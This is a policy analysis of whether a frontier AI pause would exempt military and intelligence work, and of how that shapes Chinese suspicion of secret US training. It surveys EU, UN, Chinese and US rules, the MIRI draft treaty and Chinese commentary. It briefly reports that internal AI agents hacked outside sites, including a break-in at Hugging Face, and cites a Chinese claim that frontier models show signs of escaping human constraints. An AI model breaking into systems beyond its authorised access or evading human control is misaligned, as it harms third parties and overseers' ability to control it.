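# Military exemptions from a frontier AI pause and Chinese suspicion of secret US development

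## What a civilian-only pause on frontier AI would be

A pause on frontier AI is a law or international agreement that stops or slows the training of the most capable AI models. Its advocates want time to learn how to control such systems before anyone builds stronger ones. The best-known calls for a pause in 2026 came from people who work at American AI companies, and those calls were mostly about what companies do. A civilian-only pause would bind those companies but leave armed forces and intelligence agencies free to continue. Negotiators could write that exemption into the text, or a government could cheat. Either possibility affects whether China would join, because its models are behind American ones. A Chinese leader who orders the country's laboratories to stop has to consider what the Pentagon is still doing.

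### What frontier training takes

Frontier training means training at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day. An AI model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. In training, the developer runs text, images and problems through the calculation, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months.

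Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A very large training run takes roughly 10²⁷ of them. One Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need 10¹² seconds, or roughly 32,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s would need about four months at peak speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach it. Ordinary processors are far too slow because they can't do enough multiplications at once. The AI chips must also keep exchanging results, which takes fast memory and very fast links between them.

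A frontier run needs a data centre built for the purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months and the fastest buildout of a frontier facility so far at about four months. Governments can consider limiting frontier training mainly because it needs such large facilities.

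### What a pause would stop

"Pause" and "pacing" cover different measures. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign an agreement capping the computing power used to train a model, and notes that AI would still improve under it, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) uses "pacing" to mean that laboratories run their research below full speed, for example under a cap on the computing power they spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants something looser. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training"; companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

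In November Amodei added a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

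These differences affect which military activities a pause would cover. A ceiling on training does not restrict the use of existing models, in weapons or anywhere else. A cap on spending by "laboratories" does not cover a defence ministry that trains its own models, unless the drafters include it.

### Three ways an armed force could carry on

The simplest form of civilian-only pause is a military exemption, a clause that leaves defence or national security work outside the rule. Training under such a clause would not break the agreement, and the other parties would know that it may be happening, but not how much. How far the pause restricts military AI would depend on whom the clause covers, because American agencies already buy from the companies that a pause would bind. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic introduced a Claude Gov series for national security customers in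 June 2025, won a Defense Department contract that July, and so made Claude the first frontier model cleared for US classified networks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June 2026 that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations.

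A military exemption that covers contractors would let a company keep training under a defence contract in the same buildings where the pause was meant to stop it. An exemption limited to computers that the state itself runs would allow much less training. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) proposes an agreement that separates military from civilian applications through an "AI cartel". That separation is difficult because one general model can serve both, as Claude does.

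Agencies could also do a great deal of secret work without breaking any rule or needing an exemption. They could run existing models on a larger scale, adapt them with classified data and improve their algorithms, all while staying below a ceiling on training. Parrack, who argues for pacing on American national security grounds, counts it as an advantage that the United States could keep deploying more AI than China across the economy "and, if needed, the military".

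A covert programme is hidden training that breaks the agreement. Finke mentions proposals for signatories to jointly hold the keys to one another's AI chips, so that they could shut them down, but cautiously assumes that no such system exists. Without one, the main reason to comply is the damage a violation does to a state's reputation, which happens only if others find out.

Chinese observers may find it hard to tell whether a guarded building full of chips is being used for exempt work, classified work within the limits, or work that breaches them, because it looks much the same in each case. Their suspicion can therefore persist even if the agreement contains no exemption.

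### Why the trailing power sees a different bargain

How far China trails depends on the measure. Finke uses about seven months, from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a similar figure for hacking ability, the skill closest to an intelligence agency's work. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download, and the strongest of them are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which relies on general benchmark scores, puts the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. All these estimates rest on models that outsiders can test, so they leave out whatever laboratories or agencies hold back, which is what a suspicious government would most like to know.

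The lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack puts it at about nine to one and regards it as the real American advantage. Suppose, roughly following Parrack's argument, that the United States has nine units of AI computing power and China has one. If China spends half of its unit on research, the United States can match that and have 8.5 units left to run AI, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. Research speed does not rise in proportion to computing power, because experiments cannot be run perfectly in parallel. Parrack guesses that a leading US laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast.

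A halt that bound everyone would offer China, the weaker side, some benefit, since it could train up to the ceiling while American laboratories stayed there. That prospect worries many Americans, although Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that the fear of China winning through an American slowdown misreads Beijing's capabilities. Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI", and a Chinese reader can take him at his word. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, does the same from the American side, arguing that China will not sign a pacing deal that makes it permanently second, so Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one.

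An American military exemption would remove much of what China would gain from a universal halt. Suppose the US leads China by seven months and the halt lasts two years, the upper end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. If US agencies kept developing models at the old speed while all Chinese training stopped, the gap between the two countries' best models would grow to 31 months. Starting from Raschka's figure of three months, it would grow to 27, so the length of the halt matters far more than today's gap.

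This illustration assumes the worst case from Beijing's point of view and is not a forecast. Agencies without the companies' chips and staff could not maintain the earlier pace, and China would presumably want its own exemption. But the same exemption would favour the side with more chips, especially if it covered the companies' data centres.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Beijing calls the controls an attempt to hold back Chinese development. Amodei wants to keep them while the two countries coordinate on safety. To a Chinese negotiator, this could look like a request to stop development while the US keeps its advantage in chips. In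 2026 the US also applied export controls to models, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest ones. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. The order was unrelated to a pause, but it showed how quickly the US government can decide who gets to use a frontier model.

### The debate in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, and their governments planned a follow-up dialogue on AI. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites. In OpenAI's case, a group of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Both companies paused training on new models and, according to the Center for American Progress, largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards.

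On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed it. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

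The letter does not mention armed forces, intelligence agencies or classified work. The closest it comes is a remark that "each company—and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The remark treats countries as competitors, and the letter leaves open whether a slowdown would apply to their own programmes.

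Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would not slow down too. Now he cited the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI, and the Hugging Face break-in, and proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would admit outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, the democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

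Neither Amodei's list of these steps nor the definition of pacing mentions military or classified work. The steps would place evaluators inside companies, but they don't provide for any inside government agencies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but the US and Chinese governments did not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the Chinese would never pause, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Xi's state visit to the United States in late September nevertheless produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but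 no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed American legislation with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and a general power to pace the frontier. The duty to admit evaluators would apply to "all frontier AI companies", but the waiting period attaches to the model, so read literally it would also cover a model held by an intelligence agency. It is unclear whether Amodei intends this.

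## How existing AI rules and pause proposals treat the military

Existing AI laws and resolutions usually exclude defence, so a pause adapted from them would start with a military exemption. The wording of these exclusions varies, and in a pause those differences would determine how much AI training could continue.

### Exempting a use, a user or a developer

Drafters can exempt a use of AI, such as choosing military targets, no matter who builds or runs the system. They can exempt a user, such as a defence ministry, for everything it does with AI, including payroll. Or they can exempt a developer, such as a defence contractor, for all its models, however customers use them.

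A company might train a large model under a defence contract and later sell a civil version. A rule that exempts military use would apply to the civil sale but not the training. A rule that exempts only the armed forces would apply to the company's training, so a ministry that wanted an exempt model would have to train one itself. A rule that exempts contractors would let the company train the model and perhaps sell it too, unless the exemption covered only work done under the contract.

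### European law

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies.

Recital 24, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, describes the situation of the company in the example almost exactly. If someone uses a military system for civilian work, even temporarily, the act applies, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply. The act also applies to systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, although armed forces can still use them. It does not apply to an army's use of a civilian system. The company could therefore build its defence model without following the act, but would have to make the civilian version comply.

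The phrase about entities matters because EU judges had taken a narrower view. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception in EU law covered only what governments do without involving private firms, which is close to exempting a user. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), member states then pushed for wording that also covers private firms, arguably against the court's case law. That case law ranks above the act, so a future ruling could narrow the clause. The same article says suppliers with both civil and security customers will probably need at least one version of a system that complies and one that does not, and that a version built only for exempt customers is unlikely to be profitable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the act in July, changed other parts of Article 2 but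 not the military clause.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further in its convention on AI. Article 3(4) states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The national security exemption is weaker. A government "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the treaty's explanatory report extends the national security exemption to any type of entity, so a contractor could benefit.

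Both clauses exempt a subject area, which is broader than a use. "Matters relating to" defence could include research and procurement as well as weapons. Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. The company's training run would fall outside the convention on both grounds. Once the company sold the civil version, its government would have to address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to the company or by taking other suitable measures.

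The convention's defence exclusion is weaker evidence about a pause than it looks, because the drafters did not weigh up military AI and decide to exempt it. The European Commission (2025) traces the exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence altogether. The convention has signatories outside Europe, including Canada, Israel and Japan, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

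### Two tracks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has addressed civilian and military AI in separate, non-binding resolutions. In March 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI, led by the United States, and in July a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build and use AI. Both concerned civilian applications, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes".

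China has thus put a military exclusion into a text of its own, with more than 140 co-sponsors, so it can hardly object to such clauses in principle. But China gave up nothing by including this one, because the resolution asked rich countries to share technology and no army stood to gain or lose from it. In a halt on training, the same exclusion would determine what a rival could keep building. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also told reporters that China was "in broad support" of a separate resolution on military AI.

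The military exclusion grew as states negotiated the next major text, which set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" described only an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third revision applied the limit to the new resolution itself. The version that states adopted in August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also applies it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The panel assesses evidence on AI's risks but has no mandate to assess a defence ministry's training programme. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The membership was approved 117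 to 2, with China in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The UN General Assembly did not take up military AI until its 2024 session, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). That December it adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a resolution that "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". In November 2025, the United States and Russia opposed two more resolutions on military AI in committee, Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly later adopted both, one by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Outside the UN, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed its declaration, but the United States and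 China did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

General-purpose models can serve both civilian and military customers, so they do not fit either track. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, criticised the split in 2024 partly because no standard existed for telling the two domains apart. It also argued that safety and trustworthiness requirements should apply to military AI at least as much as to civilian AI.

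The split nevertheless persists. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance. The resolution concerns non-military uses (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026), and Russia's deputy ambassador confirmed that it leaves out military ones (Kommersant, *Зампостпреда при ООН*, 2026). The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. A pause that grew out of this civilian track would probably also exclude military uses, unless governments chose to reopen the question.

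### Chinese and American rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, its main rules for chatbots and similar services, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. An army laboratory would fall outside the measures for the same reason as a company's in-house research team, even without a clause about defence. A company could also train a model under a contract with the PLA and would come under the measures only when it offered a civil version to the public.

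Chinese laws in other fields explicitly treat the armed forces separately. The 2021 Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. A Chinese AI law built on that model would let the PLA's leadership write the rules for military AI.

American federal rules use the category "national security system". US law defines it by function, as a computer system that an agency or its contractor runs for intelligence work, the command of forces, weapons or a similar mission, but not for routine administration such as payroll. Systems that handle classified information also count. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use AI excludes national security systems. The exemption depends mostly on how a system is used, so it covers contractors who run exempt systems but not the Pentagon's ordinary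 office software. The memorandum governs agencies, so it would not restrict the example company's training.

### Why a use exemption works differently in a pause

None of these laws and resolutions caps the size of the models anyone may train. They deal mainly with products, services and the effects of using them, at a stage when the use is known. The European approach works reasonably well here because the law can apply to a military product that moves into civilian use.

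Training happens before a model is sold or used. If negotiators copied Article 2(3) into a ban on training above a certain size, a company could carry out its largest run ever for the defence ministry, and the training would already be finished by the time it wanted to sell a civil version. A separate ban on release could block the sale, but the ministry would still have the model, and the company would still have the code and a staff that had learned how to build it. The word "exclusively" would not help much, because a company could train a general model only for the ministry and decide a year later to sell it.

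Governments gave up little by exempting defence from rules on chatbots or product safety. In a pause, the same exemption could let the most dangerous training continue. The precedents are therefore better evidence of how governments usually draft rules than of what they would accept once they had decided that the training itself was the danger.

### What pause proposals cover

Public calls for a pause tend to be too short to settle whether it would cover the military. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It mentions neither companies nor armed forces. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on all AI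 labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should include "all key actors", without specifying whether these included defence ministries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to that letter in *Time* by calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Few other proposals rule out these exceptions so explicitly.

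Some longer proposals do not include the state as a participant. Finke lists several, including a 2023 scheme by Alaga and Schuett for "coordinated pausing", in which AI developers agree to stop together when a model shows dangerous abilities. A ministry that trains its own models would not need an exemption from such a scheme, because it would never have joined. In Finke's own scenario, the signatories are states, and military AI is among the risks that might persuade them to sign.

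MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely, has written the most detailed terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is an annotated draft treaty. Under Article IV(1), each state agrees not to conduct training runs above the limits or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The first commitment covers armies and intelligence agencies, since they belong to the state, and the second covers companies, including defence contractors. The ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of a very large run today and slightly less than China's DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The company in the example could not train its large model, whoever was paying.

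A military purpose would not excuse it either. Article II provides that training which breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The rule is this broad on the reasoning that a superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would threaten everyone.

The draft allows some activities to exceed the ceiling under international oversight. Article IV(4) mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by the head of the treaty's technical body, but not defence. A defence project could in theory qualify under the open-ended last category, but the United States and China would each hold a veto. An American military exemption would therefore need China's acquiescence, and China would know about it.

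Scher and colleagues also seem to have expected the rules to cover governments' data. States would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance, along with its code and training data, and the commentary lists classified data among the material that the access rules should protect.

No government has put this draft forward, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet. It is useful mainly as a worked example of a pause without a military exemption. Armed forces could still train or adapt models below 10²² FLOP without approval, which would take 16 H100s about a week. For a larger adaptation, such as 5 × 10²² FLOP on classified data, the Pentagon would need written approval from a Chinese inspector, and the PLA would need it from an American one.

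## The Chinese case against a pause that others could evade

Chinese officials and commentators have mostly been responding to proposals far looser than MIRI's draft treaty, especially Amodei's September essay. They often complain that the Americans who call for a slowdown would not slow down themselves. This complaint is nearly always about American companies, and the best-known Chinese statements do not extend it to the Pentagon or the National Security Agency.

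### What Chinese critics say about slowing down

Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, the telecom industry analyst Ma Jihua said of AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Qi (2026) reported the remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Ma thinks American firms have become nervous as Chinese models have improved, and predicts that none of them will really slow down. Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, told the same paper that the talk of runaway AI is a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them a decisive lead.

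Amodei's wish to preserve the American lead gives some support to Ma's view of the motive. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked an Anthropic policy paper as advice to Washington on how to slow China's AI. When Anthropic proposed pacing three months later, Chinese commentators could readily explain it the same way. In Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, made the point more politely, saying that the rules for AI should not become a tool for locking in some countries' existing advantages.

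Ma's prediction has held up less well. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the model better against theft. Sam Altman wrote in another essay that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026) describes both essays. But six weeks is a short delay, and nobody in Beijing can check either company's account.

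Export controls strengthen the complaint. Some analysts already regard American chip restrictions as a slowdown that one country has forced on another, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). On that view, a pause would slow China a second time. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies design.

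The Foreign Ministry's answer to a reporter on 14 September does not commit Beijing for or against a pause that binds everyone. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only get in the way of sound AI governance. Qi presents this as an answer to the "slow down" narrative, but China.com (2026), which carried the exchange in Chinese, records that the reporter had asked about American AI companies calling China's AI a threat to the United States. Guo was objecting to that description of China.

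### The two conditions

The clearest Chinese terms appeared two weeks earlier, as the two governments prepared for talks on AI, when the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) published a commentary attacking Anthropic. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) and others read it as a statement of Beijing's conditions. In a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, CCTV first asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from mere competition in technology. It then demanded that Washington prove its rules "equally effective against its own companies" before asking China to restrict the release of models or disclose their risks. Its demands included third-party audits of American companies.

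The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met most of the second condition. The US government has held back Anthropic and OpenAI models but has so far not acted against Chinese open-weight models. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI from January 2028.

Because the condition refers to "companies", the United States could meet its literal terms by pausing all commercial training while letting the Pentagon continue. A government worried mainly about secret military training would presumably have asked for rules that also bind the American state. CCTV may not have been thinking about government agencies, since the talks concerned the release of dangerous models and not their training. It may also have seen that a demand to inspect the Pentagon would invite a demand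 to inspect the PLA. It is unclear from the commentary which explanation is right. Still, a Chinese negotiator could easily extend its principle, that whoever asks for rules should submit to them first, to the Pentagon.

Some Chinese objections would apply even to a perfectly enforced pause. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Faisal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao opposes restrictions on AI motivated by one worry or another. Gong Ke, another senior adviser, wanted evidence and market forces to set the speed of development, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Removing a military exemption would answer Ma's complaint but would do little to persuade Gao or Gong.

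### How close Chinese sources come to the military question

Chinese military spokesmen have had chances to raise US military AI training but have talked about other things. On 24 September a reporter asked Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, about press reports that US forces were using AI widely in their operations. Jiang's answer was about how armies use AI. He said that humans must stay in charge of it and that weapons must remain under human control and within international rules, according to Sina Finance (2026). Ten days earlier the PLA's news website (2026) had carried the Foreign Ministry's remarks about fear-mongering, under the headline that tales of an AI threat serve nobody's interests.

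CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a state television programme about the September summit, described a memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the armed forces to become "AI-first", and showed him promising to win the race. The presenters also retold a CNN story in which an American analyst's chatbot wrongly reported that a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. The story could easily have reminded Chinese viewers of the Yinhe, the Chinese cargo ship that Washington wrongly accused in 1993 of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. The presenters concluded that rushing into military AI carries enormous unknown risks. They treated the Pentagon's programme as dangerous in itself and did not connect it to a pause.

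Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, comes closest to accusing Washington of a double standard. *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (Suo, 2026) reports his response to a former Pentagon official's warning in *Foreign Affairs* that China might use advanced AI as a weapon. Wang called the warning a thief crying "stop thief" and pointed to the many reports of American forces using AI models in the war with Iran. Suo's article adds that the US military's ties to Silicon Valley are nothing new. If the armed forces and the companies work that closely, a rule that binds only the companies leaves an obvious gap. Wang does not draw that conclusion, and he was discussing the use of existing models.

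Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that neither China nor the United States will give up an advantage in military AI on its own initiative. The argument appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Because the two countries lack trust and good channels of communication, each fears falling behind and invests more, and each sees the other's new deployments as pressure to do the same. Qi thinks recognising a shared danger is not enough to break this cycle. If Qi is right, a Chinese planner would expect American agencies to continue development wherever a pause allowed it, and an American planner would expect the same of the PLA.

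None of these speakers says outright that American defence or intelligence agencies would keep training under a pause. That argument is pieced together from three separate claims, each made by a Chinese speaker: that American calls for restraint serve American primacy, that the Pentagon wants to win the AI race, and that both armies act out of suspicion. Together the claims make the worry very plausible, but they do not establish that it is what stops Beijing from negotiating.

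Chinese experts also have reasons for keeping armies out of the first agreements. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, notes in Xiao and colleagues that mutual transparency about strategic weapons is hard to achieve and that verification remains a problem. Sun advises the two governments to build on principles they already share, such as human control of nuclear weapons, and not to rush into detailed military talks. Following that advice would produce civilian rules first. China's preference for easier subjects could therefore help produce a pause with a military exemption, which might later give Beijing a reason to distrust the pause.

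### Chinese warnings about losing control

A Chinese government that did not believe in the danger would have little reason to accept any pause, even one that no country could evade. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, described the danger in unusually strong terms. Qing Yuan (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI improves very rapidly, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival, and Qing Yuan adds that no country can control such risks alone. Qiushi's website republished the passage on 27 November.

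According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some may read it as the journal's view and not a change of policy, and that the Chinese term can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan's essay proposes red lines, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but it does not ask anyone to slow down.

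Qing Yuan, who gives the clearest warning about loss of control, also argues that the great powers now find it hard to cooperate on controlling military AI or assessing risks jointly. The essay blames "individual countries", whose export controls and exclusive groups it says have worn away trust between the great powers. It recommends rebuilding that trust by first cooperating on subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

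Other Chinese experts would accept some limits. Faisal reports that Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance and moderated the Hong Kong panel, warned that the companies with the best models may not know in advance when a model will break through the boundaries they set. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian and co-authors argue that AI's help with cyberattacks and biological weapons threatens both countries, and they recommend joint discussion of safety testing. Xiao also told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to CCTV, in *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) that measures against misuse and a channel for reporting AI incidents are in China's interest. Even Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

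These positions overlap with Amodei's more than September's exchanges suggest. That month the Chinese authorities published a third edition of their AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents and AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, told reporters there was "more common ground than people might assume" (The News International). But the two sides often mean different things by risk. According to Yuyuan Tantian, Americans worry about a catastrophe that ruins human society, while the Chinese side worries about concrete harms when people use AI. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so negotiators can agree on a phrase but disagree about what it refers to.

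Beijing may also think it can control its own laboratories. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a possible Chinese response to a rogue AI as pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. The Center for American Progress infers that the Communist Party fears an uncontrollable model from an American company more than one from its own, because competitors and investors put American companies under intense pressure. If this American guess about Chinese thinking is correct, Beijing has a selfish reason to want American training stopped, and it should care whether the stop includes classified work. A model that escaped from a military data centre would be no less dangerous to China than one that escaped from a company, and Chinese officials would probably know less about it beforehand.

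### How much a leaky pause might cost China

A simple calculation helps to compare these fears. It is the author's illustration, with invented inputs, and comes from no Chinese source. Suppose China stops all frontier training and keeps its word, while American agencies may or may not continue. The expected growth of the gap between the two countries' best models is then

**growth of the gap = p × s × t**

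Here p is a Beijing planner's estimate of the chance that the United States secretly continues development during the pause, s is the pace of that work as a fraction of its speed in an open race, and t is the number of months before China finds out, or the full length of the pause if it never does. The result is in months of progress at race speed.

If there is an even chance that the United States continues development (p = 0.5), at two-fifths of race speed (s = 0.4), for two years without discovery (t = 24 months), its lead would grow by an expected 0.5 × 0.4 × 24 = 4.8 months. Added to Finke's estimate of a seven-month American lead, this gives an expected lead of 11.8 months. The earlier worst case, in which the lead grew from seven months to 31, is the same calculation with p and s both equal to 1.

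The 4.8-month increase is an average of two possible outcomes. The gap would not grow if the United States kept its word, but it would grow by 9.6 months if the United States continued development. A cautious government would prepare for the 9.6-month increase.

Changing the inputs shows where the cost comes from:

| Case | p | s | t (months) | Expected growth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected covert programme, never found | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24 | 4.8 |
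| The same programme, found after six months | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Written exemption, state-run computers only | 1 | 0.1 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Written exemption that includes contractors | 1 | 0.8 | 24 | 19.2 |

A written exemption makes the training legal, so p is close to 1 and there is no prospect of discovery. If the exemption covers contractors, China loses four times as much as it would from the suspected covert programme. If it covers only state-run computers, China could lose half as much. The scope of the exemption therefore matters more than whether the text contains one. The values of s in the table are guesses, and how fast American agencies could train on their own machines is a separate question.

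Finding a covert programme early helps China less than the second row implies, because laboratories cannot restart at once. Suppose China needed three months to bring its teams and data centres back to frontier training, while the United States returned to full speed as soon as the secret came out. Multiplied by the even chance that a secret programme existed, that delay would add 1.5 months to the expected gap, bringing it to 2.7 months. China could shorten the delay by keeping staff and equipment ready, but American observers might then suspect it of planning to break the agreement.

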